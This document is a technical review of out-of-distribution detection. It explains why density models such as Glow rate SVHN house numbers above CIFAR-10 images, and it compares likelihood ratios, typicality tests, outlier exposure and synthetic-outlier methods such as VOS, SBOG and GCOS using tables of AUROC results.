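The model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles assigned a higher density to house numbers than to its training images. The difference between the house numbers and the CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 bits per dimension, which over 3,072 pixel values corresponds to a density about $10^{994}$ times as high (own calculation).

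A model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers, so the failure did not occur in reverse. But Nalisnick and colleagues found the original failure in two other types of density model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. In Glow, it was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models did not remove it. Images of a single colour had an even higher density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

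Part of the explanation is that the two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixels vary less. If a model has learned a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, samples from a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.5 have an average log-density 0.375 higher than samples from the standard Gaussian itself, because they stay closer to the peak. Over 784 independent dimensions, the difference is 294 (own calculation). Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a simplified version of Glow, which predicts a higher average log-density for SVHN whatever the network's parameters. As the explanation predicts, moving pixel values towards grey raised the density of both datasets.

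Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a more general formula, which they credit to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For normal data P, foreign data Q and a model $p_\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

where H is entropy. If the foreign data have much lower entropy than the normal data, the left side can be negative even when the model fits P perfectly. Kim and Yoon tested this by adding noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy. With a standard deviation of only about 1% of the pixel range, the noise raised AUROC from near 0 to almost 1.

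### The typical set

A region can have high density and still contain almost no samples. The density of a 784-dimensional standard Gaussian is highest at its centre, but draws lie about 28 units away, as in the importance-sampling example. The log-density at distance r is r²/2 lower than at the centre, which is about 392 nats (natural-log units) for a typical draw.

Samples rarely fall near the centre because so little of the volume is there. The volume of a thin shell grows as $r^{783}$, so a shell at 28 units has about $10^{236}$ times the volume of an equally thin shell at 14 units. The density in the outer shell is lower by a factor of about $10^{128}$, so it receives about $10^{108}$ times as many draws (own calculation).

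The typical set is the region where the log-density is close to its average over the distribution's own samples. Almost all samples fall there, although the density may be higher elsewhere. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. That image has the highest density, but samples never look plain grey. They suggest something similar happens with house numbers, since the CIFAR-10 model never generates images that look like house numbers.

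Researchers disagree about how much of the failure comes from this geometry and how much from errors in the models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that some energy-based models, another class of density model, give these foreign images a lower density. But its experiments suggest that those models' densities can be inaccurate away from the training data.

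### What normalizing flows learn from images

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute the failure to what flows learn. Many flows consist of coupling layers, which leave part of an image unchanged and use it to transform the rest:

$$y_{\text{rest}} = \bigl(x_{\text{rest}} + t(x_{\text{kept}})\bigr)\,e^{s(x_{\text{kept}})}$$

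Here s and t are outputs of a neural network. A large s raises the calculated density directly, but it also magnifies the bracketed term, which lowers the density under the final Gaussian. If −t closely predicts the missing pixels, the bracketed term is near zero, so the layer can use a large s without this penalty.

The kept and missing pixels often alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can predict a missing pixel from its neighbours. This works for almost any smooth image. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on fashion pictures could predict the missing pixels of handwritten digits, which it had never seen. House numbers are easier to predict than most photographs because they have large areas of similar colour.

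Restricting the capacity of the prediction network made a flow trained on fashion pictures correctly give digits a lower density. The same change helped less when the flow was trained on faces, as SVHN images still had a slightly higher density. These results support the paper's explanation but do not rule out a contribution from the typical set.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better density estimates would not fully solve the problem, because density depends on how the data are represented. Under the change-of-variables formula that normalizing flows use, stretching a region lowers its density and compressing it raises the density, even though the data have not changed.

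For a standard Gaussian, let the new coordinate be the share of draws below x. The point 0 becomes 0.5 and the point 4 becomes 0.99997. In the new coordinate, the data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so both points have a density of 1 and a density threshold can no longer separate them. A typicality test also fails, because every point has the same log-density.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that, under mild conditions, a change of coordinates can give each point any chosen density, provided the chosen densities all stay above some fixed positive number. A suitable choice can therefore reverse the original ranking of points by density. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives further examples in which density-based searches fail after a change of coordinates.

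The density of ordinary pixel values can mislead in the same way. Le Lan and Dinh constructed an image in which most pixels were various shades of black, about one in 1,000 was white and one in 10,000 was a particular dark grey. The shades of black covered 1,000 times as much colour space as the white, so black and white had the same density. A person would notice the white pixels, but a density threshold picks out only the dark grey ones.

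They also proved that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. This matters for DOPING because its discriminator checks only whether the latent vectors as a whole follow a Gaussian, which does not guarantee that the rarest examples lie at the Gaussian's edge. The need to reconstruct the data probably makes extreme rearrangements less likely, and the MNIST results suggest that the edge did contain useful samples.

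### Foreign inputs that a tail generator never produces

If a density model assigns house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, a generator trained to produce low-density samples will avoid house numbers. TailGAN's density term, for example, would push its samples away from them. A detector trained on the generator's samples would then have no training examples resembling house numbers that were labelled abnormal.

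The same gap appears in the 784-dimensional Gaussian. If the density threshold is set so that 5% of normal data falls in the tail, the tail begins about 29 units from the centre (own calculation). A generator can cover that whole boundary without producing any samples near the centre, even though an input there would be just as unlike the normal data.

The detector might still reject such inputs by extrapolating from other negative examples, but an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests that this is unreliable. They trained a flow to give CIFAR-10 images a high density and CelebA faces a low one. The flow learned to separate the two datasets, but it gave SVHN images about the same density as CIFAR-10 images. They contrast this with earlier work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, where a large, varied collection of outlier images pushed the density of all the other test datasets below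 that of CIFAR-10.

Only methods that rely on density fail this way. OMASGAN, which uses a discriminator instead, reached an AUROC of 0.76 for SVHN, while scoring by density alone can give an AUROC well below 0.5.

### Likelihood ratios and typicality tests

Likelihood is another name for the density that a model assigns to an input. Ren and colleagues compare the likelihoods from two models. One is trained on normal data and the other on copies in which a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%, has been replaced. The replacements destroy most of the meaningful structure but leave general features such as large plain backgrounds. The score is

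$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)}$$

and a low value suggests that the input is OOD. If both models assign the background about the same likelihood, it cancels out. Le Lan and Dinh note another advantage: a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But the second model amounts to a guess about how anomalies are distributed.

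With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the OOD data, the ratio raised AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931. With fashion pictures and digits, AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994. Ren and colleagues also tested DNA sequences from newly discovered classes of bacteria, and AUROC rose less, from 0.626 to 0.755. They tuned the method on other OOD data, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 images. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the problem as only partly solved, because developers still have to identify the background statistics and train a model of them.

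The typicality test by Nalisnick and colleagues flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. It takes a batch of M inputs and measures

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M -\log p_\theta(x_m) - \hat H\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the training data. The threshold comes from repeated samples of held-out normal data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of normal batches.

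The batch test works only if the likelihoods differ. A model trained on CelebA faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same distribution of likelihoods as the faces, so the test could not separate them even with very large batches. Kirichenko and colleagues also object that real inputs seldom arrive in batches that are entirely normal or entirely out-of-distribution. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) addresses this by testing single inputs. It maps each input back to a flow's noise space and checks whether the result fits the expected Gaussian.

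### How well the replies work in newer tests

Kim and Yoon compared several methods on ten pairs of datasets, using the same residual flow for all the likelihood-based scores. The table gives AUROC for seven of the pairs. The typicality scores are for the version that compares an image's log-likelihood with the average for normal data. The method in the last column uses a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet instead of the flow, and scores an image by how similar its features are to those of the closest training image.

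| Normal data | OOD data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Typicality | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.851 | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.446 | 0.949 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.363 | 0.989 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.972 | 0.770 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.183 | 0.608 | 1.000 |
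| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.979 | 0.087 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Ratios and typicality both greatly improve the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result, but each falls below 0.5 on at least one other pair. The ratio fails almost completely on fashion pictures shown to a digit model, which is otherwise an easy case. A developer who does not know which foreign inputs to expect therefore cannot safely choose between the two methods from the SVHN result alone.

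*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises such methods for reducing a model's output to one or a few numbers. Its own method uses the likelihoods from many nodes inside the model, but tests batches rather than single inputs.

A more accurate density model does not reliably fix the problem either. As Li and colleagues made the covariance in a generative model less accurate, its OOD detection steadily improved. They also found that a diffusion transformer, a newer type of image generator, could fail badly at the task.

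Learned features gave the most consistent results. Kirichenko and colleagues had already found that replacing pixels with features from a network trained on ImageNet raised a flow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 and SVHN from 0.06 to 0.73. Kim and Yoon's similarity score, which uses no density model, reached at least 0.94 on all ten pairs.

Their own method, SPEM, combines the two approaches. It adds more noise to images whose features are less similar to the training data, then measures the likelihood of the noisy image. It worked about as well when they replaced the image with noise of the same strength, which suggests that most of its performance came from the features. The flow helped more when the similarity scores were weak. In a simulation with scores that had an AUROC of only 0.76, SPEM reached 0.82 with SVHN as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data.

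These feature-based results depend on a neural network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. Kim and Yoon tested only common image datasets, and a developer working with network traffic or factory sensors may have no comparable pretrained network.

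## Outliers from feature space and diffusion models, compared with GANs

Learned features gave the most consistent scores in Kim and Yoon's tests, and they are also convenient for generating outliers. Several methods since 2021 sample outliers as feature vectors, and others use diffusion models to turn such vectors into images. Both kinds usually score well above the GAN of Lee and colleagues in comparisons that include it. Training with real photographs from other sources as outliers had already done so in 2018.

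### Real images as outliers

Outlier exposure trains a detector on a large collection of real data unrelated to its task. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers on the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal }(x,y)}\bigl[-\log P_\theta(y|x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier }x}\bigl[H(\mathcal{U}, P_\theta(\cdot|x))\bigr]$$

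where H is the cross-entropy between a uniform prediction and the classifier's own. This differs from the uniformity term of Lee and colleagues only by a constant, log K, so the classifier gets the same training signal and only the source of the outliers changes. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removal of every image that also appears in CIFAR.

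Hendrycks and colleagues also ran Lee and colleagues' public code, but with its default settings and one model for all the test datasets. They then fine-tuned the GAN-trained classifier on real outliers. They treat OOD images as the positives, so their false alarm rate is the share of normal images the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD images.

| Normal data | Measure | No outliers | GAN outliers | GAN, then real outliers |
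|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | False alarm rate | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 0.672 | 0.693 | 0.779 |
| CIFAR-100 | False alarm rate | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |

The GAN raised AUROC by about 0.02, far less than Lee and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10. The stronger baseline and the lack of tuning on each OOD dataset probably explain most of the difference.

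Variety among the outliers mattered more than their number. With only 50,000 of the web images, the detector did almost as well as with the full set. But when the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier came from ten CIFAR-100 classes, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged 78.5%, compared with 85.1% for 30 classes and 85.3% for 50. Copies of the training images with added noise did not help, because the classifier memorised what the noise looked like.

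The outliers did not have to lie near the normal data. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the classifier, it improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse at detecting noise. This counts against the assumption behind tail generators that a detector trained at the boundary will also reject everything further out. Closeness did matter for text, where the outliers helped much more after preprocessing had removed superficial differences from the normal data.

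Training with real outliers also reduced the density problem with house numbers. A PixelCNN++ density model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.158 on SVHN house numbers, and two further passes of training with outliers raised it to 0.758. But the developer needs a large and varied collection of the right type of data.

### OpenGAN needs real outliers to choose a discriminator

Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, combined real outliers with a GAN. Their discriminator D learns to give high scores to normal data and low scores to both kinds of negative:

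$$\max_D \min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal }x}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier }x}[\log(1-D(x))] + \lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The generator is trained to fool D, and therefore to copy the normal data, as in an ordinary GAN. With $\lambda_o = 0$, the method reduces to an ordinary GAN, called OpenGAN-0. The best results came from both training the networks on feature vectors from the last hidden layer of a trained classifier instead of on pixels, and using a validation set of real outliers to choose which saved copy of the discriminator to keep.

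The second change addresses a problem that Wang and colleagues had described, that the discriminator gets worse late in training. Kong and Ramanan tried keeping the last copy of the discriminator, or the one with the lowest training error, but neither worked. Salehi and colleagues list unstable training and irreproducible results among the general problems of GANs in this field. A validation set helps in choosing when to stop training, but it has to contain real outliers.

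These outliers need not resemble the ones that arrive later. In one test, the normal data were TinyImageNet objects and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST or Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The researchers used one of the four outlier datasets for training or selection, then tested on all four. When the test outliers came from a different dataset than the one used for training or selection, a simple classifier of normal against outlier features had an average AUROC of 0.893, while OpenGAN-0 reached 0.980 (own calculation). Adding the real outliers to the GAN's training also gave 0.980.

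OpenGAN-0 also scored 0.973 when some CIFAR classes were normal and the others were outliers. But this score is probably too high, because it comes from the same validation images that Kong and Ramanan used to select the discriminator.

In a harder test, the detector had to find unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel in Cityscapes. OpenGAN-0 had an AUROC of 0.709, slightly below the 0.721 of plain softmax confidence, and a version trained on image patches instead of features scored 0.549. With real outlier pixels for training, the simple classifier reached 0.861 and the full OpenGAN reached 0.885. Generated features therefore added 0.024, much less than the real outliers did.

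### VOS draws feature vectors and discards most of them

In 2022, Xuefeng Du and colleagues introduced Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which replaces the GAN with a much simpler generator. During training it repeats these steps:

1. Store recent feature vectors for each class.
2. Fit a Gaussian to each class.
3. Draw many vectors from each Gaussian and keep only the least likely.
4. Train the network on its usual task, plus a loss that separates the kept vectors from real features.

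The loss uses an energy score computed from the K raw class scores $f_k$ for a feature vector z:

$$E(z) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^K e^{f_k(z)}$$

If one of ten classes scores 10 and the others score 0, the energy is about −10. If all ten score 0, it is about −2.3. Adding 5 to every class score lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so energy keeps information that softmax loses. A small function converts the energy into a probability that the input is normal, and training pushes the probability towards 1 for real features and 0 for virtual outliers.

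Step 3 uses the wasteful rejection sampling that tail generators are designed to avoid, but drawing a feature vector takes very little compute because no network has to run. If a class has 128 features and the method keeps one draw in 10,000, each kept vector requires 1.28 million random numbers, about as many values as in nine colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The kept vectors lie about 14.0 standard deviations from the centre, compared with 11.3 for a typical draw (own calculation).

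A program could avoid even this waste by choosing a random direction and placing a point exactly 14.0 standard deviations from the centre, because a Gaussian's density depends only on that distance.

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) lists results for object detectors, which locate and name objects in photographs. The normal objects came from the PASCAL VOC dataset and the unfamiliar ones from MS-COCO and OpenImages. The last two columns use the usual threshold, at which the detector accepts 95% of normal objects.

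| Method | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, OpenImages | OOD accepted, COCO | OOD accepted, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 0.837 | 0.830 | 56.9% | 58.7% |
| GAN of Lee and colleagues | 0.837 | 0.827 | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| VOS | 0.887 | 0.852 | 47.5% | 51.3% |

The GAN did no better than an energy score applied to a detector trained without outliers. VOS improved all four figures and left accuracy on the normal objects almost unchanged.

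### From sparse neighbourhoods to diffusion images

A Gaussian poorly describes a class whose features form a curved or lopsided cluster. Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis (NPOS, 2023) makes no assumption about the cluster's shape. It finds training features whose nearest neighbours are far away, draws new points around them, and rejects any that fall too close to the data.

Dream-OOD (2023) generates images of outliers with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. It first learns a feature space that matches images to the text embeddings of their class names, the vectors that guide what Stable Diffusion draws. It then samples unlikely points in this space and generates an image from each. Two later methods choose the points differently. NCIS (2024) uses an invertible network to model classes whose features form complicated shapes, and BOOD (2025) moves the features of a normal image until they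 cross the classifier's decision boundary.

*Beyond Empirical Support* (Sun and Liu, 2026) compares these methods with its own, Sinkhorn Boundary Outlier Generation (SBOG). The table gives averages over five OOD datasets for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of larger photographs. The OOD datasets include house numbers, scenes and textures, so most are far from the normal data.

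| Source of outliers | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: OOD accepted | ImageNet-100: AUROC | ImageNet-100: OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 0.692 | 87.4% | 0.670 | 85.4% |
| VOS | 0.795 | 74.0% | 0.900 | 49.0% |
| NPOS | 0.859 | 46.7% | 0.890 | 44.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 0.902 | 40.3% | 0.920 | 38.8% |
| NCIS | – | – | 0.933 | 33.9% |
| BOOD | 0.974 | 10.7% | 0.924 | 35.4% |
| SBOG | 0.972 | 12.4% | 0.969 | 15.3% |

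The GAN comes last by a wide margin, but it is the 2018 design, which generates pixels. The comparison omits OpenGAN, whose tests show how much a GAN can gain from working on features instead of pixels.

The diffusion methods also have an advantage over the GAN. Stable Diffusion learned from a vast collection of captioned web images, so its outliers contain information that is not in the normal data. In this respect the diffusion methods resemble outlier exposure, which the comparison leaves out. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from where a method places its outliers and how much comes from the generator's training images. Sun and Liu also took some rows from earlier papers, so the training conditions may differ.

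### Does it matter where the outliers lie?

SBOG measures how poorly the training data support a candidate point z:

$$E_\varepsilon(z) = -\varepsilon\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-d(z,z_i)/\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_n$ are the training features, d is a distance, and ε controls how quickly a training point's influence fades with distance. With ε = 0.1, three training points at distances 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give a value of 0.21, and three at distances 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give 0.87 (own calculation). The formula comes from optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

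The method starts from the training features with the highest values, adds random noise to them, and discards candidates that are too well supported or no longer resemble their class. It keeps the remaining candidate with the highest value, and Stable Diffusion turns that candidate into an image. About half of all candidates are usable because the starting features are already sparse.

Candidates chosen for low density alone often belong to the wrong class. Adding the resemblance check raised the share of the highest-ranked candidates that belonged to the intended class from 38% to 82%.

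Sun and Liu report that their measure chose better starting points than a kernel density estimate, which averages a small bump of density around each training point. But they also prove that the two rank points identically if their measure uses squared Euclidean distance and the same amount of smoothing, so any advantage must come from a different distance or amount of smoothing.

Their experiments on time series provide a test that was missing for OMASGAN. They kept a detector called CARLA unchanged and replaced only its negative examples. Over five datasets from servers, spacecraft and water plants, the average F1 score was:

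| Negative examples | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.340 |
| CARLA's own | 0.362 |
| Sparse by nearest-neighbour distance | 0.390 |
| Sparse by kernel density | 0.393 |
| SBOG | 0.432 |

The placement of negatives seems to matter here, since every method that looked for sparse regions beat random negatives, but the effect varied between datasets. On one of the water-treatment datasets, SBOG raised the F1 score from 0.606 to 0.625 but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.402 to 0.369.

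### Outliers in the directions where data vary least

Karzanov and Detyniecki's method, Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis (GCOS), searches along directions in which normal features hardly vary. It finds these directions for each class with principal component analysis, then starts at the class centre and moves along one of them or an average of several. A point's score is its squared distance from the centre, with each direction measured in its own standard deviations. A binary search finds where this score passes the 95th and 99th percentiles of held-out normal data, and GCOS picks a random point between the two as the outlier.

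The search discards no draws because it places each outlier directly in the chosen band. However, the resulting points differ from ordinary tail samples. If a class had 128 Gaussian features, the band along a single direction would run from about 12.5 to 13.0 standard deviations from the mean (own calculation). A point placed there would be extremely unusual in that direction and exactly average in the other 127, whereas a real tail sample is slightly unusual in many directions.

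Training then asks for a gap of at least m between the scores of normal features and outliers:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; S(z_{\text{normal}}) - S(z_{\text{outlier}}) + m\bigr)$$

In the main version, S is the logarithm of a weighted sum of exponentiated class scores, which is essentially the energy with its sign reversed. As printed, the loss therefore gives outliers lower energy than normal data, although the detector treats high energy as evidence that an input is OOD. One of the signs in the paper is presumably a mistake.

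A similar slip may explain a strange result in an experiment that converts scores into p-values, the share of held-out normal images that look at least as unusual as the test image. On dog breeds this version had an AUROC of 0.024, which means that its ranking was almost perfectly backwards. Karzanov and Detyniecki suggest that the held-out sets were too small, but that would push AUROC towards 0.5.

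### Synthetic outliers against detectors without them

The main GCOS tests use OOD images close to the normal data: digits in swapped colours, unseen dog breeds, industrial parts with defects, and retinal photographs showing other eye diseases. The table gives AUROC, and the averages for the five-seed row were calculated for this report.

| Method | Digits | Dogs | Parts | Retinas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
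| Energy score, no outliers | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.949 | 0.697 | 0.846 |
| VOS | 0.947 | 0.993 | 0.804 | 0.705 | 0.862 |
| Dream-OOD | 0.960 | 0.790 | 0.947 | 0.734 | 0.858 |
| NCIS | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.965 | 0.753 | 0.920 |
| GCOS, main result | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.792 | 0.935 |
| GCOS, mean of five seeds | 0.929 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.766 | 0.914 |

NCIS and GCOS beat the energy score on all four datasets, so synthetic outliers can help with nearby OOD data. VOS and Dream-OOD are less reliable, because each did worse than using no outliers on at least one dataset. GCOS's lead over NCIS disappears in the average over five seeds.

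Karzanov and Detyniecki also list six detectors that work on an already trained classifier, with average AUROCs between 0.678 and 0.705. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 0.846 for energy, which needs no extra training either. One of the six, which uses the largest class score, had an AUROC of 0.584 on dogs, compared with 0.884 for energy. With ten classes, the largest score and the negative energy differ by at most log 10, or 2.3, so a gap this wide on the same network would be surprising. The six detectors may have used differently trained networks, in which case their low AUROCs are weak evidence about the value of outliers.

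For distant OOD data, the results depend on the normal dataset. ASH, which removes or rescales some of a finished network's activations, needs no outliers:

| Normal data | OOD data | Energy, no outliers | ASH, no outliers | VOS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.854 | 0.861 | 0.883 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.764 | 0.836 | 0.745 | 0.768 |
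| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.755 | 0.730 |

GCOS was best on both CIFAR-10 tests, but a detector that uses no outliers was best on both CIFAR-100 tests. This may be because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, which makes each class's shape harder to estimate.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also contain similar kinds of object, so each is a nearby OOD set for the other. GCOS's advantage on nearby data doesn't extend to this pair. Its AUROC was lower than that of VOS both when CIFAR-10 was the normal set (0.825 against 0.871) and when CIFAR-100 was (0.725 against 0.765).

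Differences in training can affect AUROC more than differences between methods. On ImageNet-100, Karzanov and Detyniecki started from a network already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and measured an average AUROC of 0.943 for GCOS and 0.941 for VOS. Sun and Liu's table lists 0.900 for VOS on the same four OOD datasets.

### A learned search for unfamiliar graphs

Researchers have also synthesised outliers for graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. *Learning to Explore* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces random draws with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Its method, PGOS, first trains an encoder that groups similar graphs into clusters. A search program then starts halfway between two cluster centres and moves through the feature space. The method penalises the program for coming close to a cluster and pulls it back if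 it strays beyond the outermost training graph. A decoder turns the points it visits into artificial graphs, which serve as outliers for an existing detector, GOOD-D.

On ten pairs of datasets, GOOD-D alone had an average AUROC of 0.722 and PGOS had 0.834 (own calculation). PGOS was the best of 16 methods on five of the ten pairs. In an ablation on four pairs, removing the learned search lowered PGOS's average AUROC by 0.112, to about 0.734, compared with 0.727 for GOOD-D on the same pairs (own calculation). Nearly all the gain therefore depended on how PGOS chose its outliers.

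The search's reward is a fixed rule about distance from the clusters, although Sun and colleagues present the search as an alternative to fixed rules about distance or density. The reward doesn't measure whether an outlier improves the detector. Rejection sampling could apply the same rule by drawing random points within the outer limit and discarding those too close to a cluster. The paper visually compares the search with Gaussian noise around the midpoints, which is a weaker alternative.

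### Penguins on the road

In street scenes, a detector has to find an unfamiliar object before it can judge whether the object is normal. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) therefore added outliers to the photographs themselves. They used ChatGPT to list 90 things that would be unusual on a street, such as a penguin or a vacuum cleaner. Stable Diffusion painted these onto empty road or in place of familiar objects such as cars, and Grounding DINO checked the results and drew a box around each added object. The researchers then trained ordinary object detectors with one extra class for all the outliers.

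They also trained VOS on the original photographs and tested everything on real road obstacles. Average precision (AP) rewards finding objects and drawing accurate boxes around them, with a maximum of 100:

| Training | AP | Obstacles found, of 557 | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 11.3 | 142 | 144 |
| VOS | 1.4 | 16 | 17 |
| Painted outliers | 47.6 | 474 | 471 |

VOS changes how a detector classifies the objects it has already found, but doesn't train it to find new ones. This may be why VOS did well on PASCAL VOC and badly here.

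A detector that takes its list of objects as text scored 48.5 on these obstacles without training on outliers. Among detectors trained on painted outliers, the best scored 57.6, but one with a smaller network scored only 48.8. Large-scale pretraining can therefore achieve much of the same effect as training on outliers.

The choice of strange objects mattered little for the smaller detector. Twenty of the 90 objects also appeared in the test images, and removing those 20 lowered AP by at most 1.5 points. A quarter of the painted outliers gave most of the improvement. Accurate labels mattered more, because Stable Diffusion sometimes replaced a car with another car instead of the requested object. Ilyas and colleagues found 1,307 such cars that would otherwise have been labeled "outlier". Restoring the original images raised AP for cars from 51.0 to 54.7.
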